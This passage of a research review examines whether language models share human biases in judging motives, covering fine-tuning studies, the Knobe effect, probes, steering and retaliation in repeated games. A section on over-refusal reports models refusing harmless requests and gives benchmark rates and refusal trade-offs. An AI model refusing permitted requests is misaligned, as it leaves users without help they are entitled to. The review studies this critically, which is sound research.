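The simplest way for a language model to acquire these biases is to copy the judgments of motive that people write down. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* offers copying as one possible explanation for a different pattern, in which both people and models reason worse from premises that are nonsense or contradict common beliefs. The experiments suggest that training on enough human text can produce such errors without any specifically human mechanism.

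A model could also overestimate how often people bump into others on purpose, because people are more likely to write about deliberate bumps than accidental ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 bumps are deliberate, and that people write about half of the deliberate ones but only one in 20 of the accidents. The resulting text describes 50 deliberate bumps and 45 accidents. Even if every writer is right about his own bump, a model that took its prior from this text would start with a 53% probability that a bump was deliberate, when the correct figure is 10%.

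Models can also acquire human biases in post-training, from written example answers and from raters' preferences. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) suggests, without testing the idea, that written answers may teach a model to behave like the people who wrote them, while raters may reward whatever they expect a sensible person to say.

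Finally, developers train some models on text from other models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model's preferences passed to another model through paraphrased text, even when the text had nothing to do with the preference or contradicted it. If suspicion can spread the same way, removing statements that express suspicion from the training text won't stop it.

### Swapping the instruction data

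In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested whether a model's biases depend more on its pretraining or on its later training. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, which contain example requests and answers. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, consists of conversations with an assistant. Flan, which went with T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

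The researchers trained each model on each dataset and repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If biases come from the instruction data, the models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other, whether they started as OLMo or T5. If biases come from pretraining, the models that started as OLMo should resemble each other.

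The study measured 32 biases, mostly by asking a model two versions of a question and comparing its answers. For example, to test whether an irrelevant number influences the answer, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction expected of people.

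Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases. If we treat each model's 32 scores as a point in space, two models with the same starting point were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different starting points were 1.33 apart. The average distance was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of biases and that instruction data only adjusts them.

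Their results support pretraining over instruction data, but both differences are small. The published ratio of between-group to within-group variation implies that grouping models by pretrained model explains roughly 20% of the variation in these scores, compared with 13% for grouping by instruction data and 9% for grouping at random. Much of the rest is noise from training and testing. When the researchers retrained each model on its original dataset and averaged the results over three seeds, the biases correlated with those of the developers' version at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

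The two pretrained models differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the experiment can't show that human text caused the difference. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small number of additional weights, which may have preserved more of the original model than ordinary fine-tuning would. To address this, they analysed versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, and found the same pattern.

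The experiment explains why models differ, which is not the same as explaining where a bias comes from. The scores before and after the original developers' fine-tuning show why this matters:

| Bias | OLMo, before | OLMo, after | T5, before | T5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
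| Letting beliefs affect judgments of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All three biases were close to zero before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved OLMo and T5 in opposite directions on the first two, and most models kept their direction when the researchers swapped the datasets, so something in the pretrained model must have determined the direction. The third bias rose sharply in both models. If every instruction dataset produces a bias, swapping datasets cannot show that the instruction data is responsible.

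### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

The Knobe effect is the tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one, even when the person responsible foresaw the side effect and didn't care about it in either case. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested for this effect in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 40 stories about harmful side effects and 40 about helpful ones. In one harmful story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring.

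The researchers asked pretrained and fine-tuned versions of six models how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10, and repeated the questions 283 times. The average ratings were:

| Model | Pretrained, harmful | Pretrained, helpful | Fine-tuned, harmful | Fine-tuned, helpful | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 8B | 5.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
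| Mistral 7B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning produced a clear Knobe effect in every model. Raimondi and colleagues compared the models with 22 people, who gave harmful side effects a rating of 7.6 and helpful ones 4.5, a gap of 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models had a wider gap than people did, although the researchers write that models often amplify human biases. The gap in the Llama and Mistral models was about half as wide as in people.

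Most of the fine-tuned models also rated *helpful* side effects as more intentional than their pretrained versions did. Mistral's ratings of helpful side effects rose by 2.8 points, more than the gap that opened between its ratings of harmful and helpful ones. So fine-tuning may have raised ratings of intent in general, as well as making them depend on harm.

The pretrained models' ratings are harder to interpret. A pretrained model continues text and has had little practice at answering questions, so it may produce a number with little connection to the story. In that case, its ratings would show no Knobe effect even if the model had learned one from human writing. Researchers could check this by including stories in which the act is plainly deliberate or plainly accidental. If a pretrained model rates those alike, its equal ratings for harmful and helpful side effects are only weak evidence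 that it lacks the Knobe effect.

Raimondi and colleagues think that fine-tuning amplifies an asymmetry already present in the pretrained model. This would reconcile their results with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning affects how it shows. But fine-tuning data could instead introduce the Knobe effect directly, since the people who write and rate answers have the bias too. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning a pretrained model only on arithmetic and computer code. If the model then showed the Knobe effect, the effect must have come from pretraining.

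### Replacing internal activations

The researchers also tried to remove the bias. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a set of numbers called activations to the next. The researchers ran the same story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers process the result. They tried this at each layer. At the layer where it worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in the 8B Llama model, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma model.

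Raimondi and colleagues' result shows that the later layers of a fine-tuned model don't produce the bias when they receive the pretrained model's activations. They conclude that the bias is located in particular layers and that developers can remove it without retraining the model. That conclusion is too strong. Activations carry the results of all the earlier layers, so swapping them discards much of what fine-tuning changed up to that point, not just one layer's contribution.

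Scores on other tests also suggest that the swap partly undoes fine-tuning in general. Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained model's 43%. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to 64%, close to its pretrained version's 63%. Gains on some tests offset losses on others, so the average loss was about 1%, which is why Raimondi and colleagues describe the losses as minor.

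A gap of zero might not be an improvement, since a model that gave every story the same rating would also have no gap. We would need to know whether the altered models could still distinguish deliberate acts from accidents.

### Retelling stories

Fine-tuned models may also favour bad news when they pass on a story. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise a story, then summarise that summary, then summarise the result. They used stories from five earlier experiments with people and ran five such chains for each.

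Like people, ChatGPT kept more negative events than positive ones. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, for example, it was more likely to keep unpleasant details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, than pleasant ones, such as a move to business class. The story also included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, as people had. This result resembles hostile attribution, but it comes from a single story.

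The preference for threats was stronger. When given a report on a new running shoe, ChatGPT tended to keep warnings, such as that the strap could cause sprained ankles, and drop lesser complaints, such as that the fabric might smell. This was reasonable, because the report was meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the preference comes from the training text. People remember and repeat threatening stories, so more of these stories survive in writing. A difference between ChatGPT and people fits this idea. In a chain of people retelling a story about a married couple, the early retellers remembered more of the details that broke gender stereotypes, and only later ones favoured the stereotypical details. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from its first summary onward. That suggests it had learned the results of human retelling rather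 than the way human memory works. But the researchers tested only a finished model and did not examine its training text, so they could not rule out an effect of post-training.

Later studies suggest that models do not always make stories darker. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* used 1,068 human raters and found that a story's emotions stayed stable when either people or ChatGPT retold it. The study counted newly invented details as well as surviving ones, so the result might mean that ChatGPT keeps the bad events and adds enough cheerful material to balance them.

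Newer models may tone down negative emotion. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash. Emotions in the texts weakened, especially negative emotions about moral wrongs. On average, only 8.8 of the 26 facts and other details in a news article about library renovations survived. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared.

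These results don't directly contradict the 2023 experiments. A retelling can keep the fact that a strap sprains ankles while dropping the anger about it. The instructions also differed, because Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share the important parts with another AI agent. A more informative test would be to give the 2023 stories to current models and count how often they turn the man with the bag into a thief.

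Other studies find that models change the tone of a text, but not always in the same direction. *CLEAR* (2025) cites several studies in which model-written text was more positive than human text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that when models summarised product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of cases with Llama and GPT-3.5 models and in 21% with a smaller model. A tendency to move all text towards a mildly positive tone could explain both results, as well as Ghafouri and Ferrara's.

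### Explaining success and failure

According to Pettigrew's theory, people blame an outsider's character for bad acts and attribute good ones to luck. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested three fine-tuned models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, for a similar pattern. In one example, Wei, who is Chinese, wins a national maths competition, and the model chooses effort, ability, an easy task or good luck as the reason. Other prompts change the person's gender, race, religion or nationality, or describe a failure.

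The researchers calculated a score by adding the probabilities that a model gave to effort and ability, then subtracting those it gave to the task and luck. For example, if a model gave effort 50%, ability 20%, the task 10% and luck 20%, the score would be 0.4. On average, the models attributed people's successes to the people themselves and their failures to circumstances. This pattern is generous about failure and is the opposite of how Pettigrew's prejudiced observers treat outsiders.

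Raj and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. Qwen did tend to attribute East Asian people's successes to external causes when the prompt also described another person's success. But the models gave mostly external explanations for the outcomes of both white and Black men, and they attributed more responsibility to Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women for their outcomes than to men from the same groups. When the prompt described only one person, the significance tests compared each group's score with zero, not with other groups' scores.

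The models also gave quite different explanations. Aya, the smallest, mostly gave the task or luck as the cause, while the larger two most often gave effort. We would expect more agreement if all three had simply copied a common human pattern. Because Raj and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, we can't tell at which stage of training these differences arose.

### Overestimating how rational people are

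Liu and colleagues found a tendency that models share with human observers but not with human decision-makers. They asked several 2024 models to predict which option a person would choose in thousands of problems involving gambles. A typical problem might offer a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. Its predictions were closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

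They also tested the reverse inference, from what someone chose to what that person likes. For example, a girl who takes one red sweet instead of a blue and a green one together probably likes red more than a girl who takes a red sweet instead of a single blue one. People had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each showed a liking for one sweet, and their rankings closely followed a model of rational choice. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.97. So it inferred other people's preferences much as human observers do and, like them, assumed that others choose rationally.

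Liu and colleagues suggest that editors may be part of the cause, because they remove mistakes and bad logic from the books and articles that models learn from. Published writing would then make people seem more sensible than they are, and it might also make bumping into someone seem deliberate more often than it is.

The prompt may also explain much of the gambling result. When GPT-4o had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between its answers and the better-paying option fell from 0.94 to 0.28. Asking for reasoning encourages the model to calculate which gamble is better, and it may then give that answer without accounting for how people's choices differ from the calculation.

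An observer who thinks people choose carefully may also be too ready to conclude that they wanted or accepted a harmful result, and so to judge it intentional rather than accidental. This link is speculative, because the people in these experiments chose between gambles or sweets and harmed nobody.

### Fading biases and familiar tests

Only some human biases seem to weaken in newer models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people did, but the advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. Asking models to decide rationally also reduced their biases.

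Models can also differ from people in ways that have little to do with a model's age or size. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of models cooperated more than groups of people and were more alike. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether an evaluator's preference for long answers would spread through an AI agent's stored memories. The preference spread only in the oldest model tested, although the result for one newer model comes from a single exploratory run.

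Newer models may appear less biased only because their training text included the tests, a problem researchers call contamination. The text may describe a famous experiment, the usual human answers and why they are wrong. A model can then give the textbook answer to that experiment yet make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation. This could explain the rational answers that Bini and colleagues found.

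Contamination can also make an unbiased model appear biased, if it repeats what people usually say. Raimondi and colleagues' test of the Knobe effect is vulnerable to this because it used stories from earlier research. The human gap is 3.15, so an unbiased model that repeated the average human ratings whenever it recognised a story would have to recognise about half of the stories to produce Llama's gap of 1.6. Repeating human averages could never produce the largest Gemma model's gap of 6.1, but a model that had learned the finding as a rule ("harm is intentional, help is not") could answer 10 and 0, a gap of 10.

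Several of these studies took precautions against memorisation. Liu and colleagues asked models to compare two choices at a time, in shuffled order, instead of ranking all 47. They argue that this stops a model from benefiting if it has seen the original experiment. It should prevent a model from reproducing the published ranking, but a model could still apply the theory of rational choice that the experiment was designed to test. Itzhak and colleagues mostly used a benchmark with 200 scenarios for each bias, some of them machine-generated. Few models will have memorised the exact wording, but that helps less if a model recognises the structure of the test.

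A better check is to change a story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. If Bill doesn't know that his gadget is dangerous, the intent rating should fall sharply. A model that still gives a high rating is probably responding to a familiar pattern rather than to what Bill knew. The same check would work for the story about the muddy sneakers, which is publicly available along with decades of research on how aggressive children answer such questions. If the story is changed so that John trips over a loose paving stone before he bumps into the other child, a model that still calls the bump deliberate has missed the evidence that it was an accident.

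## Whether language models read hostility into ambiguous acts

The most detailed evidence on how models judge motives suggests they are less suspicious than people, at least about one kind of act. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers imagine working at the same clinic and rate 12 possible motives from 1 to 6. The motives fall into four groups of three: duty, helping others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad.

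Wu and Shi compared existing ratings from 867 people with those of ten models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered as 200 simulated people per version. The table shows how far the models' ratings were above or below the human ones when Dr Bauer reported the fraud:

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four recent Claude models | Five older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
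| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Wish to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

All ten models attributed less malice to Dr Bauer than people did, although in at least one case the difference was tiny. The models' ratings still followed the human pattern in other ways. Both people and Gemma, for instance, rated the wish to harm highest when he went to the press. When he stayed silent, however, Gemma rated him less favourably than people did, with lower scores for duty and helping others.

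As with John and the puddle, there is no fact about what Dr Bauer wanted, so the ratings show only that the models expected less malice.

### Motives in free text

Rating scales that ask about malice suggest it to every respondent. An earlier study used an open question instead. In it, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers, and wrote why he acted as he did. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

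In each version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people (about four to eight) named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a motive appeared in 0% to 1% of Gemma's completions. Although the human counts are small, the gap across all four versions is too large to be due to chance.

But Gemma can produce hostile explanations. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, 55% to 93% of the completions named a wish to harm. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, 0% to 7% did. This suggests that Gemma mentions malice only when the text gives a reason for it, whereas some people supply a reason themselves.

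The jump probably exaggerates how much Gemma's judgment changed, because a completion usually names only one or two motives and a grudge is an obvious choice. In the Dr Bauer story, a similar sentence raised Gemma's rating of the wish to harm by very roughly half a point on the six-point scale. That is about the size of the smallest gap between Gemma and people in the table, so even with the grudge, Gemma may have rated the wish to harm no higher than people did without it. Nobody gave people the grudge version, and they might have reacted to it more strongly than Gemma did.

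### Looking inside the model

Gemma's ratings might be low because the model represents little malice in Dr Bauer, or because post-training discouraged accusations and its answers therefore leave out malice that it does represent.

Wu and Shi used linear probes to distinguish these. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for texts with some feature and low for texts without it. They trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating, and put the probe readings and the ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposite one.

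| Motive | To compliance office: probe | To compliance office: rating | To authorities: probe | To authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings were well above the probe readings for the two good motives, but for the two bad ones both measures were close to zero and did not differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma's answers exaggerate good motives but do not hide bad ones.

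The probe for a wish to harm would probably have detected malice if Gemma had represented it, because the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. But the results don't rule out slight suppression. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.15 are in the direction suppression would produce, and more than half as large as the change of 0.20 to 0.24 that the grudge sentence caused in the two measures.

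The evidence about self-interest is weaker. A sentence saying that Dr Bauer and his colleague were rivals for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03. The probe evidently misses some of what affects the rating, so a low reading is weak evidence that Gemma represents little self-interest.

A probe can also detect information that a model doesn't use, so Wu and Shi changed the activations directly to see whether the answers changed, a method called steering. They took the difference between the average activations for texts about a wish to harm and texts about duty, and added a fraction of it at one layer. At a fraction of 0.88, Gemma's average rating of the wish to harm matched the human one. Its rating of self-interest came within 0.06 points of the human level, but its overestimate of Dr Bauer's concern for others grew from 0.53 to 0.78 points.

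Gemma's rating of duty responded differently to steering. Steering against it had little effect up to a fraction of 0.8, brought the rating to the human level at 0.90, and pushed it far below that level at 1. No single adjustment brought all four ratings to the human level.

Steering is good evidence that these activations influence the ratings, but they are not the only influence. Gemma's ratings of texts that state opposite motives differ by at least 2.3 points. Adding 88% of the difference in activations raised the rating by 0.7 points, less than the roughly 2 points that might be expected. This may be because the researchers changed the activations late in processing and only at the answer position.

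### What the story leaves untested

Wu and Shi's preprint relies mainly on one story, and they examined the activations of only one model, which has 12 billion parameters. The story also differs from the ones used to measure hostile attribution in children. Dr Bauer obviously meant to report the fraud, so readers judged why he did it, not whether it was an accident. He did nothing to the reader, whereas a child who hears about the muddy sneakers imagines being the one in the puddle. Many people admire whistleblowers, so models might infer worse motives for somebody who deleted a shared file.

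It is also unclear whether post-training made Gemma so charitable. Wu and Shi tested the pretrained version, but its ratings of texts stating opposite motives differed by only about half a point, so they couldn't usefully compare its ratings of Dr Bauer with the fine-tuned version's. Probe readings for a wish to harm were no higher in the pretrained version than in the fine-tuned one, which is limited evidence against the idea that post-training removed a suspicion learned from human text.

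Researchers could test models more directly by having them answer the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire as the person harmed in each story. Lyu and colleagues instead trained models to score people's answers to it. The stories about accidents would show whether a model sees hostility where there is none, and those about deliberate harm would show whether a model that interprets acts charitably also misses real hostility.

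### Responses to a provocation

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, gave models ten stories about everyday conflicts and put them in the position of the person provoked. Other researchers had developed the stories from interviews with offenders and other people in Canada. When the models had to choose from ten responses, ranging from "Ignore it" to hitting or tackling the other person, they consistently chose the most passive ones.

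Myers and Gao also tested five models by calculating how probable each model found ready-made passive, nonviolent and violent responses. The table shows how often each kind came first:

| Model | Passive | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 48% | 15% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 24% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 13% | 10% | 77% |

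Myers and Gao's conclusion that models camouflage violent tendencies is too strong. A model with no preference would rank the violent response first a third of the time, and only two of the five models clearly exceeded that. The probability of a passage also depends on its length and wording. If a model gives each word a probability of one half, a five-word reply is 32 times as probable as a ten-word reply, whatever either one recommends. Myers and Gao do not say whether they corrected for length.

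Their "internal" preferences are probabilities of text that the model could have written, whereas Wu and Shi's probes measured activations. The gap between the two tests may simply mean that a model responds differently when choosing from a list than when continuing a story.

Myers and Gao studied retaliation but did not test hostile attribution, because they did not ask the models why the other person had acted as he did. A model might answer "Ignore it" even if it would rate the provocation as deliberate, or favour a punch because it is imitating fiction.

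### Refusing harmless requests

Models can also misclassify their users' harmless requests as dangerous. For example, a model may refuse to answer a question about killing a frozen computer program because it misclassifies the question as one about violence. Researchers call this over-refusal. If we treat a refusal as a judgment that a request is dangerous, refusing a harmless request is a false alarm and answering a harmful one is a miss.

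Researchers measure false alarms using safe requests that sound sensitive. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from the OR-Bench collection and 214 from XSTest. A language model classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share of replies that were refusals of either kind.

This rate is hard to interpret without a test on harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything has no false alarms. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, before testing the models on questions about biological research. Eight models refused at least 95% of the harmful prompts, and seven refused between 9% and 73%.

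Current over-refusal rates vary widely. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for handling harmful prompts safely but refused 16% to 22% of the harmless ones. Across all models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (correlation 0.84). We would expect this if the models differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, rather than in how well they distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

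Anthropic reports much lower rates for its Claude models. The review *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* gives 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes over-refusal as rare. These figures aren't comparable with those for Qwen, because *SSP-Bench* deliberately uses borderline questions and Anthropic ran its own tests.

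Anthropic has made the same trade-off between errors. In cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more harmless ones. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. Because the model is more capable of cyberattacks, Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will also block some harmless requests. As with Mia's bump, a lower threshold makes sense when misses are much worse than false alarms.

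A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misjudged the user's intent. It might refuse because the information is dangerous in anyone's hands, or only because the topic sounds sensitive. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. If suspicion of the user were the main cause, we might expect the opposite pattern. Researchers could test this by asking a model for the same information with different stated purposes, and asking it how likely the user is to misuse the information.

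### Retaliation in repeated games

Researchers often study how AI agents respond to bad treatment with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are typical payoffs to the first player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3 each. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If there is always a 70% chance of another round, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat scores an average total of 3 / 0.3 = 10. Constant defection scores 5 in the first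 round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + 0.7 × (1 / 0.3) ≈ 7.3. Against a player who always defects, it is best to defect too, so players need to work out whom they are facing.

Akata and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2023. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), models such as GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but less well in games where both players gain only through trust. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube cite the same experiments as part of the evidence that models, like people, struggle to restore trust after a betrayal (*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, 2026). GPT-4 is now very old, so newer experiments are a better guide to current agents.

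*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round after the opponent defects, and forgiveness as cooperating in that round. A player who always defects therefore counts as retaliating whenever the opponent has just defected, even though the opponent's moves don't affect its choices.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four models after a single specified outcome. In one condition, the researchers told two copies of a model that one had defected while the other had cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose its next move. The table shows how often each copy cooperated when the defector had apologised:

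| Model | Defector cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

A single defection did not always end cooperation, but the models differed greatly. When a Claude agent defected without apologising, its victim cooperated only 46% of the time. The agents chose whether to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference. In a second experiment, agents could also compensate their opponents by taking on some of their penalty points. After one-sided defections, GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs returned to mutual cooperation when the apology came with compensation, but Claude and Mistral pairs did not.

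Gemini's victims defected 54% of the time, although almost every defector that apologised went on to cooperate. If these victims defected because they expected another betrayal, nearly all of them were wrong. But a victim might also defect to exploit cooperation it expects, and both motives produce the same move. Ufeoshi and colleagues asked agents why they had apologised but not why they thought the other agent had defected, so they measured retaliation but not perceived intent.

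Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, disrupted established cooperation between two Gemini agents. The agents acted as firms choosing how much to produce, knowing that more total output would lower both firms' profit per unit. Each began at 5 units, where neither could gain by changing its output alone, and gradually reached 3.75, which gave both higher profits. The researchers then raised one firm's output to 5.625. The other firm responded by producing 5, and returned to 3.75 after the researchers cut the first firm's output to 2.5.

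Yao and colleagues interpret the 5 units as punishment followed by forgiveness. But under their profit formula, the most profitable reply to 5.625 units is about 4.7, and producing 5 earns almost exactly as much. The agent might have been pursuing its own profit or returning to its opening move. The prompt they print for another game also includes an instruction to punish exploitation. If the agents in this game had a similar prompt, the agent was partly following instructions if it retaliated. As in the apology study, nobody asked the agent what it thought the other firm intended.

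### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

Tirapongprasert and colleagues came closer to measuring misread intent. They had a fairly small reasoning model (14 billion parameters) play 30-round games against five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers interrupted it after every sentence to measure which strategy it thought it was facing and how likely it was to defect.

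The model correctly identified constant defectors 96% of the time but tit-for-tat players only 51% of the time. It mistook tit-for-tat players for constant defectors more often as mutual defections accumulated. Tit-for-tat players defect only when the model has just defected, so this error resembles hostile attribution in a boy who shoves his classmates and takes their shoving back as proof that they were always against him.

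Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. Its probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong strategy, it had favoured the right one earlier.

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. The model had access to only the last ten rounds, and if both players had defected in all ten, tit-for-tat and constant defection would look identical. But even then, the model could have tested its opponent by cooperating for two rounds. With a 70% chance of each further round, this test earns an expected 7 points against tit-for-tat, which soon cooperates in return. Against a constant defector it earns only 1.6, because the model gets nothing for two rounds before it returns to defecting. Defecting throughout earns 3.3 in either case. The test is worthwhile if the model assigns at least a 32% probability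 to facing tit-for-tat.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also decoded words from the model's activations. In one round against tit-for-tat, they decoded "exploit" 605 tokens (pieces of text) before the model wrote about exploitation. They interpret this as unspoken concern about being exploited. Across all the games, though, words like this were more common against players who always cooperated than against those who always defected. The model learned to exploit the cooperators, so the words may sometimes refer to its own plans.

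Results from these games may not extend far beyond the prompts used. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that the language and wording of the instructions sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes repeating a game with different descriptions of the player, the rules and the history to check whether a finding holds.

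In the usual game, nobody defects by accident, so it also leaves out the ambiguity that matters most for hostile attribution. Researchers could add it by having the game reverse each choice 10% of the time and telling the agents so. If an agent's partner chooses to defect in 5% of rounds, the agent will see a defection in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of rounds, and only 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%, of those will be deliberate. If the agent were told how often its partner chose to defect and still called most of the defections deliberate, it would be overestimating intent. Researchers could also ask the agent, in separate questions, whether the partner meant to defect and what the agent will do next. The answers would show whether it retaliates because it mistakes accidents for deliberate defections or for some other reason.

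## What carries over from humans to AI agents and what does not

The human errors described so far have different triggers, and some are much better established than others:

| Human error | Trigger | Does it replicate? | What has reduced it | AI counterpart tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading harm as hostile | Harm with unclear intent | Yes, but the link with aggression is weak (d = 0.33) | Lessons and persuasion change answers, and may change behaviour | Partly: models judged a whistleblower more kindly than people did |
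| Assuming intent | A short time limit | Inconsistently, and the effect is small | More time, in some experiments | Partly: fine-tuned models show the Knobe effect |
| Seeing agents that aren't there | Strong expectations and poor evidence | Effect of expectations: yes. General bias: mostly no | Lower expectations | No known test |
| Seeing false patterns | Feeling out of control | Mostly no | Thinking about one's values, in one small experiment | No known test |
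| Seeing neutral news as hostile | Strong views on the issue | Yes, but the size varies widely | A machine byline, in some experiments | No known test |
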